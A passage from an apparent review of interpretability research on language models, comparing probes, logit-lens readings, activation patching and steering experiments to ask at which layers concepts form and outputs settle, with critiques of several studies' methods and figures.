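Here δ is the difference between the clean and corrupted states, and H contains the second derivatives of the output score, which measure how quickly the gradient changes. A value near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Restoring the missing term in several small steps reduced the error by up to 82 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the stereotype study.

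Errors in the attribution patching estimates could move the peak in either direction. *AtP* (2024) found that attribution patching can miss important components when attention weights are close to 0 or 1, as in the S-curve example. This would make early layers look less influential than they are, because a change there passes through more attention blocks on its way to the output. But *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), which tested connections between components, found that estimates were about twice as large as the real effects on average and explained only 27 per cent of the variance in those effects. Exact patching would resolve this, and testing one position in Llama takes only 32 additional runs per pair of prompts.

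### Different inputs on the two sides

The probes and the attribution estimates also describe different situations. The probes were run on texts that already contained an answer, and averaged over every token, including those of the answer. The attribution estimates apply to a model that has not yet chosen an answer. A probe could do well at layer 15 because the model detects at that depth that the answer in the text contradicts the evidence. The model might use the evidence to choose its own answer at a different depth.

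The gap is much smaller when the measures are comparable. In Llama, probe scores began to rise around layer 8 and the attribution effect became detectable at layer 11, so the gap between onsets is three layers instead of 17. Tumurchuluun and colleagues note that their percentages compare only the peaks.

The study trained separate probes for 24 combinations of category and language in each model, which is a start toward testing for coupling. Each combination's best probe layer could be correlated with its output layer, but the correlation is undefined if the output layer is the last one for every combination. It would be better to replace the output layer with the layer where the effect, measured with exact patching, first reaches half its final size.

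### Two senses of one word

Ambiguous words allow a closer comparison, because a researcher can read the meaning and the prediction in the same column. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) tested GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). The researchers used homonyms such as "bank", whose senses are unrelated, and words such as "mouse" that have gained a newer sense. Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted a sentence for each sense, and the researchers edited the drafts. Depending on the model, they kept 156 to 167 pairs of homonym sentences and 86 to 94 pairs for the other words.

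At each layer, they measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two hidden states at the ambiguous word. They also applied the logit lens to both states and calculated the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions.

A separate experiment used activation patching on sentence pairs with the ambiguous word in the same position, such as "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money". The researchers copied the hidden state at that word from a source sentence into the other sentence, then counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched the source sentence. They tested 66 to 86 homonym pairs per model.

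The table gives the results for homonyms in early, middle and late layers. Some of Llama's divergence values were infinite, so for Llama and Qwen the table gives divergence as an average rank between 0 and 1, where 1 is the layer with the largest divergence.

| Model | Cosine distance | Divergence of predictions | Top-ten overlap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 → 0.22 → 0.17 | 2.1 → 10.7 → 16.5 nats | 0.34 → 0.79 → 0.97 |
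| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 → 0.55 → 0.48 | 0.14 → 0.46 → 0.82 (rank) | 0.28 → 0.73 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 → 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.14 → 0.53 → 0.89 (rank) | 0.23 → 0.66 → 0.95 |

In all three models, the hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together, while the predictions diverged most in the late layers. Words with newer senses showed the same pattern. Scott and colleagues set the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at preliminary results, so their significance tests for differences between these layer groups are weaker evidence than the p-values suggest. In Qwen, the cosine distance rose again in the last layer, to about the level of the other layers.

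### How states can converge while predictions diverge

Cosine distance counts every direction in the hidden state, but the unembedding responds strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Suppose hidden states have three numbers and the model chooses between two next tokens, "loan" and "shore". The score for "loan" is the third number and the score for "shore" is its negative, so the first two numbers don't affect either score.

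| | State for the money sense | State for the river sense | Cosine distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | (3, 4, 0) | (−3, 4, 0) | 0.72 | 0 |
| Late layer | (0, 4.9, 1) | (0, 4.9, −1) | 0.08 | 1.52 nats |

In the middle layer, the states for the two senses differ a lot in their first number, but the unembedding doesn't use it, so both predictions are 50–50. In the late layer, the states are almost parallel because they share a large second number. A small difference in their third number gives "loan" a probability of 0.88 in one sentence and 0.12 in the other. All four states have a length of about 5, so the final normalisation would not change the comparison.

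This could easily happen in a real model. Late layers have to turn information about the word into a prediction of the next one, and the two sentences may share many plausible next words. However, the divergence figures may exaggerate how much the predictions differ. A value of 16.5 nats means the likely tokens in one sentence are typically more than ten million times less likely in the other, which is implausible for GPT-2's actual predictions after an ordinary noun.

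Such values could appear if the lens left out the final normalisation, and Scott and colleagues mention only the unembedding and softmax in their description of the method. Hidden states usually become longer in later layers. Without normalisation, the logits would grow with them, and softmax would produce more extreme probabilities. For example, if the logits for two tokens are 1 and 0 in one sentence and 0 and 1 in the other, the divergence is 0.46 nats. Multiplying all the logits by ten raises it to about 10 nats without changing the cosine distance. Part of the steady rise with depth could therefore come from the hidden states getting longer.

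The choice of sentences also guaranteed some rise, because the two columns start from the same token and the researchers kept only pairs whose next-token predictions differed by more than 0.5 nats.

### Whether the distance measures word sense

In some of the sentences, the words that reveal an ambiguous word's sense come after it, so the hidden state at the ambiguous word contains no information from them. For example, "river" comes after "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy". The most extreme cases are "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", which the researchers kept for all three models. The two sentences are identical up to "pen", so their hidden states at "pen" must be identical at every layer.

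Many other pairs differ in grammar as well as meaning. One of the patching pairs uses "bear" as a noun in "The big brown bear catches salmon well" and as a verb in "She could not bear the heavy weight". Nouns and verbs tend to precede different words, whatever the noun or verb means, so some of the divergence probably reflects the part of speech.

Scott and colleagues ran a control in Llama with reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The cosine distance between representations of the same word in the two orders was 0.11 in early layers, 0.22 in middle layers and 0.19 in late ones. The homonyms were much further apart at every layer, so position alone can't explain their distance. But the control sentences contain the same words, while the homonym sentences have different ones, so a fairer comparison would use one sense of "bank" in two unrelated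 sentences.

The control distances also rise in the middle layers and fall slightly in the late ones, even though "cat" means the same thing in both sentences. The rise and fall may therefore be a general effect of context on a word's hidden state rather than one specific to ambiguity.

### What the patching adds

Scott and colleagues interpret the near-complete overlap after patching late layers as causal evidence that the late hidden states still carry the distinction between senses. Those states do determine the prediction, but this is true of any transformer. The overlap must refer to the prediction at the ambiguous word itself, since copying a state after the last layer can't affect later positions. Replacing the last hidden state at that word replaces the entire prediction, whatever information the state contains.

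The low overlap in early layers is also unsurprising. The researchers kept only pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 to begin with, so overlaps of 0.23 to 0.34 are about what we would expect if copying the state had no effect.

Copying a state in the middle layers already replaced most of the top ten tokens with those of the other sentence, even though attention in the many remaining layers could still bring back information from the original context. By the middle of the network, the word's own column therefore contains much of what will determine the next prediction. The cosine distance also peaks in the middle layers, well before the divergence measured with the lens.

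Averages across words don't show whether the change from layer to layer is gradual for each word or sudden at different layers for different words. *We Can Predict Which Layer Will Matter Most* (2026) copied hidden states between runs of three small models, including GPT-2 Small. The output changed sharply at 62 to 71 per cent of the models' depth, although the representations changed gradually.

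Scott and colleagues' measurements could be used for a first test of whether the two layers move together, because they include cosine distance and divergence across layers for every pair of sentences. The layer where the cosine distance peaks could serve as a word's concept layer, and the layer where the divergence reaches half its final value could serve as a rough measure of when the word's predictions separate. The published results average over words and groups of layers, so they don't show whether these two layers are correlated. A reanalysis would need to apply the final normalisation, drop pairs with identical openings and compare words of the same grammatical class. It would start with about 160 homonym pairs per model before these exclusions, and could detect a moderate correlation if each word's peak is stable enough to measure.

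## What changing the hidden states shows about the link

Testing whether the output depends on a concept requires editing the hidden states, because even a perfect correlation between the layers that represent the concept and the layers where the model settles on an output would not show dependence. Repeating the same edit at every layer also shows at what depth the model uses the information. Some edits work best in the first half of the network, and others work only near the top. Most of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the edits change and at which token position.

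### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies a hidden state from a run on a source prompt into a run on a target prompt, and the remaining layers then run with the copied state in place. If the model gives the source prompt's answer, the copied state contained information that later layers use to produce that answer. If the output stays the same, the information may not have reached that column yet, or other columns may already have copied it.

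Steering instead adds a direction, v, such as the difference of means between joyful and neutral texts, to the hidden states at a layer:

`new h_l = h_l + α × v`

The number α sets the strength of the edit. Wang and colleagues rescale the direction at each layer, so an α of 0.12 always adds a vector 12 per cent as long as the hidden state. Billa adds the difference between the two groups' averages without rescaling it, so the edit is small at any layer where the averages barely differ. A weak effect at such a layer may be due to the small edit. A common control is to add a random vector of the same length, which shows how much of the effect would come from any edit of that size.

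### Translation: first the language, then the word

Translation suits patching well because the output's language can change while its meaning stays the same. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens on Llama 2 and concluded that the model represents concepts independently of the prompt's language. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) tested this by changing hidden states in the 32-layer Llama 2 7B. Each prompt gave five words with their translations and a sixth word to translate, and ended with the opening quotation mark before the answer.

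In one example, the source prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the target prompt asked for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the final quotation mark from the source prompt to the target prompt, one layer at a time. Across 200 such pairs, the likely output depended on the layer:

| Layer copied | Likely output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
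| 12 to about 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| about 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied state already specified Italian but not yet "book", so later layers used attention to bring in "lemon" from the target prompt, and the model wrote it in Italian. Up to layer 11, the state at the quotation mark seems to contain little more than the fact that an answer comes next. When Dumas and colleagues copied this state from a prompt with the same format but random words in random languages, the model translated "lemon" into Chinese as well as before.

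The concept is available at earlier layers in the word's own column. The researchers also copied the hidden states at the last token of the word to be translated, from a given layer upward. If they started at layer 15 or below, the model wrote "book" in Chinese. Starting higher was too late, because the quotation mark's column already contained "lemon". They could therefore change either the concept or the output language without changing the other.

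This independence might hold only for certain pairs of languages, so the researchers also averaged the hidden states for one concept over five source prompts with different input and output languages. If the model had a separate representation of "book" for each language, averaging should blur them. Instead, the probability of the correct Chinese word rose. It did not rise when they averaged over five prompts with the same two languages but different example words.

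However, one of the five source prompts asked for a translation from Chinese, so one of the averaged hidden states came from the Chinese word for "book", the word the model had to output. This could account for some of the increase, and repeating the test without Chinese as a source language would show how much. Averaging also helped in five other models, including Llama 2 70B, but the same objection applies if those tests used the same languages.

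The gap in depth between language and concept is less consistent across models. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, copying the middle layers produced "lemon" in Italian less often, which suggests that information about the language and the concept reaches the quotation mark at more similar depths in these models.

In Llama 2, the translated word can't settle before about layer 16 because the concept isn't yet present at the position where the model answers. This causal link between concept and output applies to the average over all pairs, so it doesn't show that a concept arriving two layers late delays the output by two layers. Researchers could test this by blocking attention from the quotation mark to the word being translated until layer 20, for example, and checking whether the output settles about four layers later than usual.

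### Editing the question and editing the answer

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) compared edits to the information in a question with edits to the model's answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B on all 144 questions of the form "Six months from January is". The models answered 70 to 95 per cent of them correctly.

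The input-directed edit uses the average hidden state at the starting month across all questions with the same starting month. Adding the February average minus the January average to the hidden state at "January" should change the answer from July to August. The output-directed edit uses the average hidden state at the last token across all questions for which the model predicted the same month. It adds the August average minus the July average to the hidden state at the last token of a question that the model would answer with "July".

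They measured how far each edit moved the model's preference towards the new answer:

`effect = (logit of August - logit of July, after) - (logit of August - logit of July, before)`

If August is 4 behind July before the edit and 1 behind after it, the effect is 3.

Input-directed edits worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers and output-directed edits in the last third. Editing the number of months instead of the starting month gave the same early pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on the question and the answer both being months. Questions about days of the week and hours of the clock gave similar results. The depth at which output-directed edits overtook input-directed ones differed between tasks by no more than 2.5 per cent of the network's depth.

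Haim and McNamee interpret this as a sharp transition from processing the context to forming a prediction. But the two edits also differ in position, since one changes the column of a word in the question and the other the last column. In the earlier experiment by Zahedi and colleagues, replacing "Russia" with "Japan" stopped working at a similar depth, because the later columns had already received information about the country. An edit to "January" would stop working for the same reason, even if the model processed context at every layer.

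Early output-directed edits have a weak effect for a similar reason. The last column contains little information about the answer at that depth, so the average states for July and August should be almost the same, and the difference between them makes a very small edit. Adding a vector of the same length at every layer would show whether early layers are insensitive to the edit or the edit was just too small.

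Haim and McNamee changed either the direction or the length of a hidden state. At the last token, changing the direction in late layers was enough to shift the answer, while changing the length had almost no effect at any layer. They suggest that length controls how sharp the prediction is, but their formula leaves out the final normalisation, which cancels any change to the overall length of the last hidden state. Entropy neurons affect confidence only because the length they add lies in directions that the unembedding ignores.

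Changing only the direction of the hidden states at the question's words hardly worked at any layer. This is harder to explain because attention and feed-forward blocks in these models also normalise a hidden state before using it. The edit replaced the whole direction with an average, so it may have removed other information that the model needed from that column.

### Emotion: the best layer to read and the best layer to steer

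Researchers often steer at the layer where a probe for the concept is most accurate. Wang and colleagues tested this practice in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, where their emotion probe was most accurate at the last layer, 27. They steered the model at each layer in turn while it replied to neutral prompts. A separate classifier estimated the probability that each reply expressed joy, anger or sadness.

Steering had almost no effect in the first six layers or the last three. It raised the classifier's estimate most at layer 18 for joy (by 0.194), layer 17 for anger (0.079) and layer 20 for sadness (0.040). The combined curve for all three emotions peaked at layer 18 with weaker steering and at layer 20 with stronger steering. The paper's comparison with the logit lens puts the peak at layer 19.

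Wang and colleagues conclude that steering works best after the emotion has become readable but before the model has committed to a word, which they place at layer 23. They also report that steering in the right layers is about 26 times as effective as steering at the probe's best layer. The figures for joy, each from 30 prompts, show where that number comes from:

| Layers steered | Change in joy | 95 per cent interval | Change with a random direction |
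|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 14, 18 and 22 | +0.549 | 0.393 to 0.693 | −0.098 |
| 18 | +0.152 | −0.004 to 0.313 | −0.067 |
| 27 | +0.021 | −0.078 to 0.128 | +0.019 |

The factor of 26 compares steering at four layers with steering at layer 27 alone, so it combines two changes. Steering at layer 18 instead of layer 27 multiplies the effect by about 7.2, and steering at four layers instead of layer 18 alone multiplies it by about 3.6. Only the factor of 7.2 is about the choice of layer, and it is very uncertain because the intervals for the two layers overlap and the effect at layer 27 is so close to zero that a small change in it would greatly change the ratio.

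The test of all 28 layers gives stronger evidence that layer 18 is a better choice than layer 27, because it used 100 replies for each emotion, layer and strength. The size of the effect also depends on how the replies are scored. When GPT-5.5 rated replies to 150 prompts, four-layer steering raised joy by 0.246, less than half the classifier's figure. Anger and sadness rose by only about 0.02.

If the concept layer is layer 20, where the probe reached 95 per cent of its peak accuracy, there is no gap between reading and steering, because the stronger steering also worked best there. Wang and colleagues had decided in advance to count the layers as dissociated if probe accuracy and steering effect peaked at least five layers apart, or if the correlation between them across layers was below 0.30. All three models they tested met the first condition but not the second, with correlations between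 0.36 and 0.55.

The last layer is also an unusual place to steer. An edit there directly changes the scores for the next token, but no later layer can combine it with the context or pass it to other columns, so it can affect the rest of the reply only through the tokens the model outputs. A concept that shapes a whole reply, such as its emotional tone, may need more processing than an edit at the last layer receives.

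In the other two models, the probe and steering peaked in opposite orders. In the 32-layer Phi-4-Multimodal, steering worked best at layer 15 and the probe at layer 25. In the 36-layer MiniCPM-o-4.5, the probe worked best at layer 10 and steering at layer 19. The best steering layers in all three models lie between 48 and 74 per cent of the depth, a region Wang and colleagues call an invariant across architectures. But three depths chosen at random would fall within a band that narrow about 17 per cent of the time. Four-layer steering towards joy also had little effect on MiniCPM, with a change of 0.022 and an interval that includes zero, so there may be little real effect to locate.

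They also propose a formula for the best steering layer:

`steering effect ∝ (probe accuracy - θ) × (layers remaining - τ)`

Either factor is set to zero if it would be negative. The formula reflects the reasonable idea that steering needs both a readable concept and enough later layers to act on it. However, θ and τ were chosen separately for each model and used to predict a single layer, so the exact match in Qwen and the near match in Phi-4 are not strong evidence. Even with two adjustable numbers, the prediction for MiniCPM was off by nine layers.

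### Task vectors work before the answer is readable

Function vectors, also called task vectors, specify what task the model should do rather than what it should output. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested them on 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or forming a plural. For each task, the study averaged the hidden states at the last token of 15 prompts that each began with five solved examples, then subtracted the average for the same questions without examples. It then added the difference, which should represent the task that the examples demonstrate, to the hidden state at the last token of new questions without examples.

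The study tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on eight phrasings of each task. It compared the layer where adding the vector worked best with the first layer where the logit lens ranked the correct answer among the top ten tokens for at least 10 per cent of questions. The best layers below are averages over the phrasings.

| Task and model | Best layer for the task vector | First layer where the answer is readable |
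|---|---|---|
| Past tense, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 13.8 | 24 |
| Plural, Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 24 |
| Capitals, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 5.2 | 30 |

Across all tasks and models where both layers could be measured, the median gap was 12 layers and the largest was 26. Averaged over all tasks, the best layer for steering was between 11 and 14 in the 32-layer models and about 21 in the 42-layer Gemma models. The paper's summary gives a range of 2 to 8, which is true only of some tasks.

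A gap makes sense if the vector acts as an instruction to name the capital, because the model then needs several layers to find it. Applying the unembedding to the vectors supports this reading, since the result is mostly meaningless word fragments rather than possible answers. The output language in the translation experiments may work in a similar way, because Llama 2 represents it at the answer position several layers before the concept.

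In 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering worked and the answer could be read with the logit lens, so the two usually go together. In 10 others, steering worked even though the answer couldn't be read with the lens at any layer.

Part of the difference in those 10 cases arises because the study measured steering success in runs with the task vector but took its main lens readings from runs without it. Without the vector or any examples, Llama-3.1-8B named only 8 per cent of capitals correctly, so a lens reading of 5.6 per cent is about what one would expect. The steering accuracy of 88 per cent for this task is also the result for the best of eight phrasings, and the average was 66.5 per cent.

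A follow-up applied the logit lens to the steered runs as well. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lens still ranked the right capital among the top ten tokens in at most 7.8 per cent of cases. At the last layer, however, the lens is identical to the model's output step. If the readings included that layer, the capital can't have been the next token in most of the successful cases. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, so the model may have written something else first. The answer may also have begun with a different token from the one the study looked for. In either case, the scoring would explain part of the gap.

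In Mistral-7B Instruct, by contrast, adding the task vector for naming an object's colour raised the lens's success rate from about 1 per cent to 92 per cent. An early instruction can therefore lead to an answer that the lens can decode in later layers.

A more flexible probe also found some of the missing answers. The study trained small neural networks on hidden states from the runs without task vectors, and trained control networks on shuffled answers. In five of the ten cases, the real network clearly outperformed its control. Three of the other five cases involved colours, which have so few possible answers that a network can often include the right one in its top ten without using the question.

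### Steering towards a particular word

Billa found that steering worked only in layers where the logit lens could already read answers, nearly the opposite of the pattern for task vectors. The main experiments used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five kinds of prompt, including simple arithmetic and sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". At each layer, Billa took the average hidden state for prompts with a particular answer, such as "November", and subtracted the average for the other prompts. Adding this difference to the other prompts' hidden states should make "November" more probable as the next token.

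For all five kinds of prompt, the lens read no answers correctly in layers 0 to 15, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Steering was most effective at layers 22 to 24. The correlation between lens accuracy and steering effect across layers was 0.78. This is partly because both increase with depth, but the correlation was still 0.51 after Billa controlled for layer number.

A trained probe was a much poorer guide to the best layer for steering. It distinguished prompts with the target answer from the others with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer, so which layer scored highest may have been due to chance. For the sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. The probe did better on arithmetic, where the corresponding figures were 0.113 and 0.130.

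Billa explains the advantage of the logit lens with an approximation. If the output step were linear, adding a direction d to the hidden state would add d's unembedding scores to the original scores. Steering towards "Paris" would then work only if d gave "Paris" a high score. This approximation is reasonable for the last few layers, where little processing remains, but not for early layers, which can transform a direction into something quite different. Task vectors steer models successfully even though the unembedding doesn't give their answers especially high scores.

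The tuned lens was worse than the logit lens at finding the layer to steer. It identified the best layer for only one of the five kinds of prompt. For analogies, steering at the layer it identified produced only 8 per cent of the effect of steering at the best layer. This makes sense because the edit has to work without the tuned lens's translator.

The lens readings are less reliable at the last layer. The logit lens should be as accurate there as the model itself, but its accuracy fell to 0.002 on geography questions in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Billa attributes this to a mismatch in normalisation. A likely cause is that some software returns the last hidden state already normalised, and the lens then normalises it again. Rana corrected this same mistake. Leaving out the last layer avoids the problem.

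Billa also tested whether steering changes what the model writes, using 20 prompts with the answer "London" and 20 with the answer "Paris". Steering Gemma-2-2B towards Paris at layer 13, the middle of the model, did not change the outputs in the examples shown in the paper. With steering at layer 22, the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". In OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, steering changed the answers at layer 13 but not at layer 8.

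### When early edits work and when late ones do

The studies agree better once they are arranged by what the edit changes:

| Study | What the edit changes | Layers where it worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Haim and McNamee | A month or interval in the question | First two-thirds |
| *Steerable but Not Decodable* | The task to carry out | On average 11 to 14 of 32, or 21 of 42 |
| Wang and colleagues | The emotion of a whole reply | 17 to 20 of 28 |
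| Haim and McNamee | The month the model will answer | Last third |
| Billa | One particular next word | 22 to 24 of 26 |

An edit has to come early enough for later layers to use it. A change to the month in a question must come before the last column takes in that month, and an instruction to name a capital must come before the model looks one up. An edit taken from the model's own states for a particular answer can't work until those states contain the answer. Logit lens readings of the answer should therefore predict the best layer for this third kind of edit, but not for edits to the question or the task.

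Differences in scoring exaggerate the contrast. Billa measured the probability of the very next token, *Steerable but Not Decodable* accepted an answer within five tokens, and Wang and colleagues judged replies of up to 80 tokens. An edit that affects the model's general approach is more likely to show its effect in a longer reply. A fairer comparison would use one model, one set of questions about capitals and one scoring method. At each layer, researchers could compare adding a direction for naming capitals with adding a direction of the same length for "Paris". If the explanation is right, the direction for naming capitals should work best several layers before the direction for "Paris".

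### Whether a settled output can still change

Billa's results show that edits can still have large effects after many outputs have reached the top rank. At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens ranked the correct next item first for 71 per cent of the sequences, and steering towards "November" had its largest effect at that layer. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that steering fails at layer 27 because the model's output is already settled by layer 23.

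An edit can have a large effect without changing the output. Suppose the model is choosing only between "Paris", with a logit of 5, and "Lyon", with a logit of 2. An edit that adds 2 to the logit of "Lyon" raises its probability from 0.05 to 0.27. Billa's measure would show an increase of 0.22 and Haim and McNamee's an effect of 2, but the model would still output "Paris". To change the top-ranked token, the edit would have to add more than 3 to the logit of "Lyon".

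An edit can therefore still change the output after the saturation layer. But the top-ranked token's lead may be small at that layer and grow in later ones, as it did in Olmo, so an edit strong enough to change the output at the saturation layer could be too weak a few layers later.

A strong enough edit can change the output at any depth, since copying the entire last hidden state always replaces the prediction. Models can also reverse an emerging answer without being edited. In Rana's experiments, the last two layers suppressed a forbidden word.

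Researchers could measure how firmly an output has settled by finding the saturation layer for each word, then applying edits of increasing size at that layer and at each layer above it. Comparing the smallest edit that changes the top-ranked token at each layer would show how quickly the output becomes harder to change. None of these steering studies reports such a measurement for individual words.

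Researchers who ignore the layer at which outputs settle can also find false differences between models. Suppose two models respond equally well to steering until their outputs settle, but one settles at 60 per cent of its depth and the other at 80 per cent. A researcher who steers both at 70 per cent might find an effect only in the second model and conclude that the first is harder to steer. Testing both models at every layer, or at the same distance before the layer where their outputs settle, would avoid this error.

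Wang and colleagues chose the four steering layers for Phi-4 and MiniCPM by relative depth, so this risk applies to their comparison of the models. But the MiniCPM layers, between 14 and 27, surround layer 19, where steering a single layer worked best. Poorly placed edits are thus unlikely to be the whole reason steering barely affected MiniCPM.
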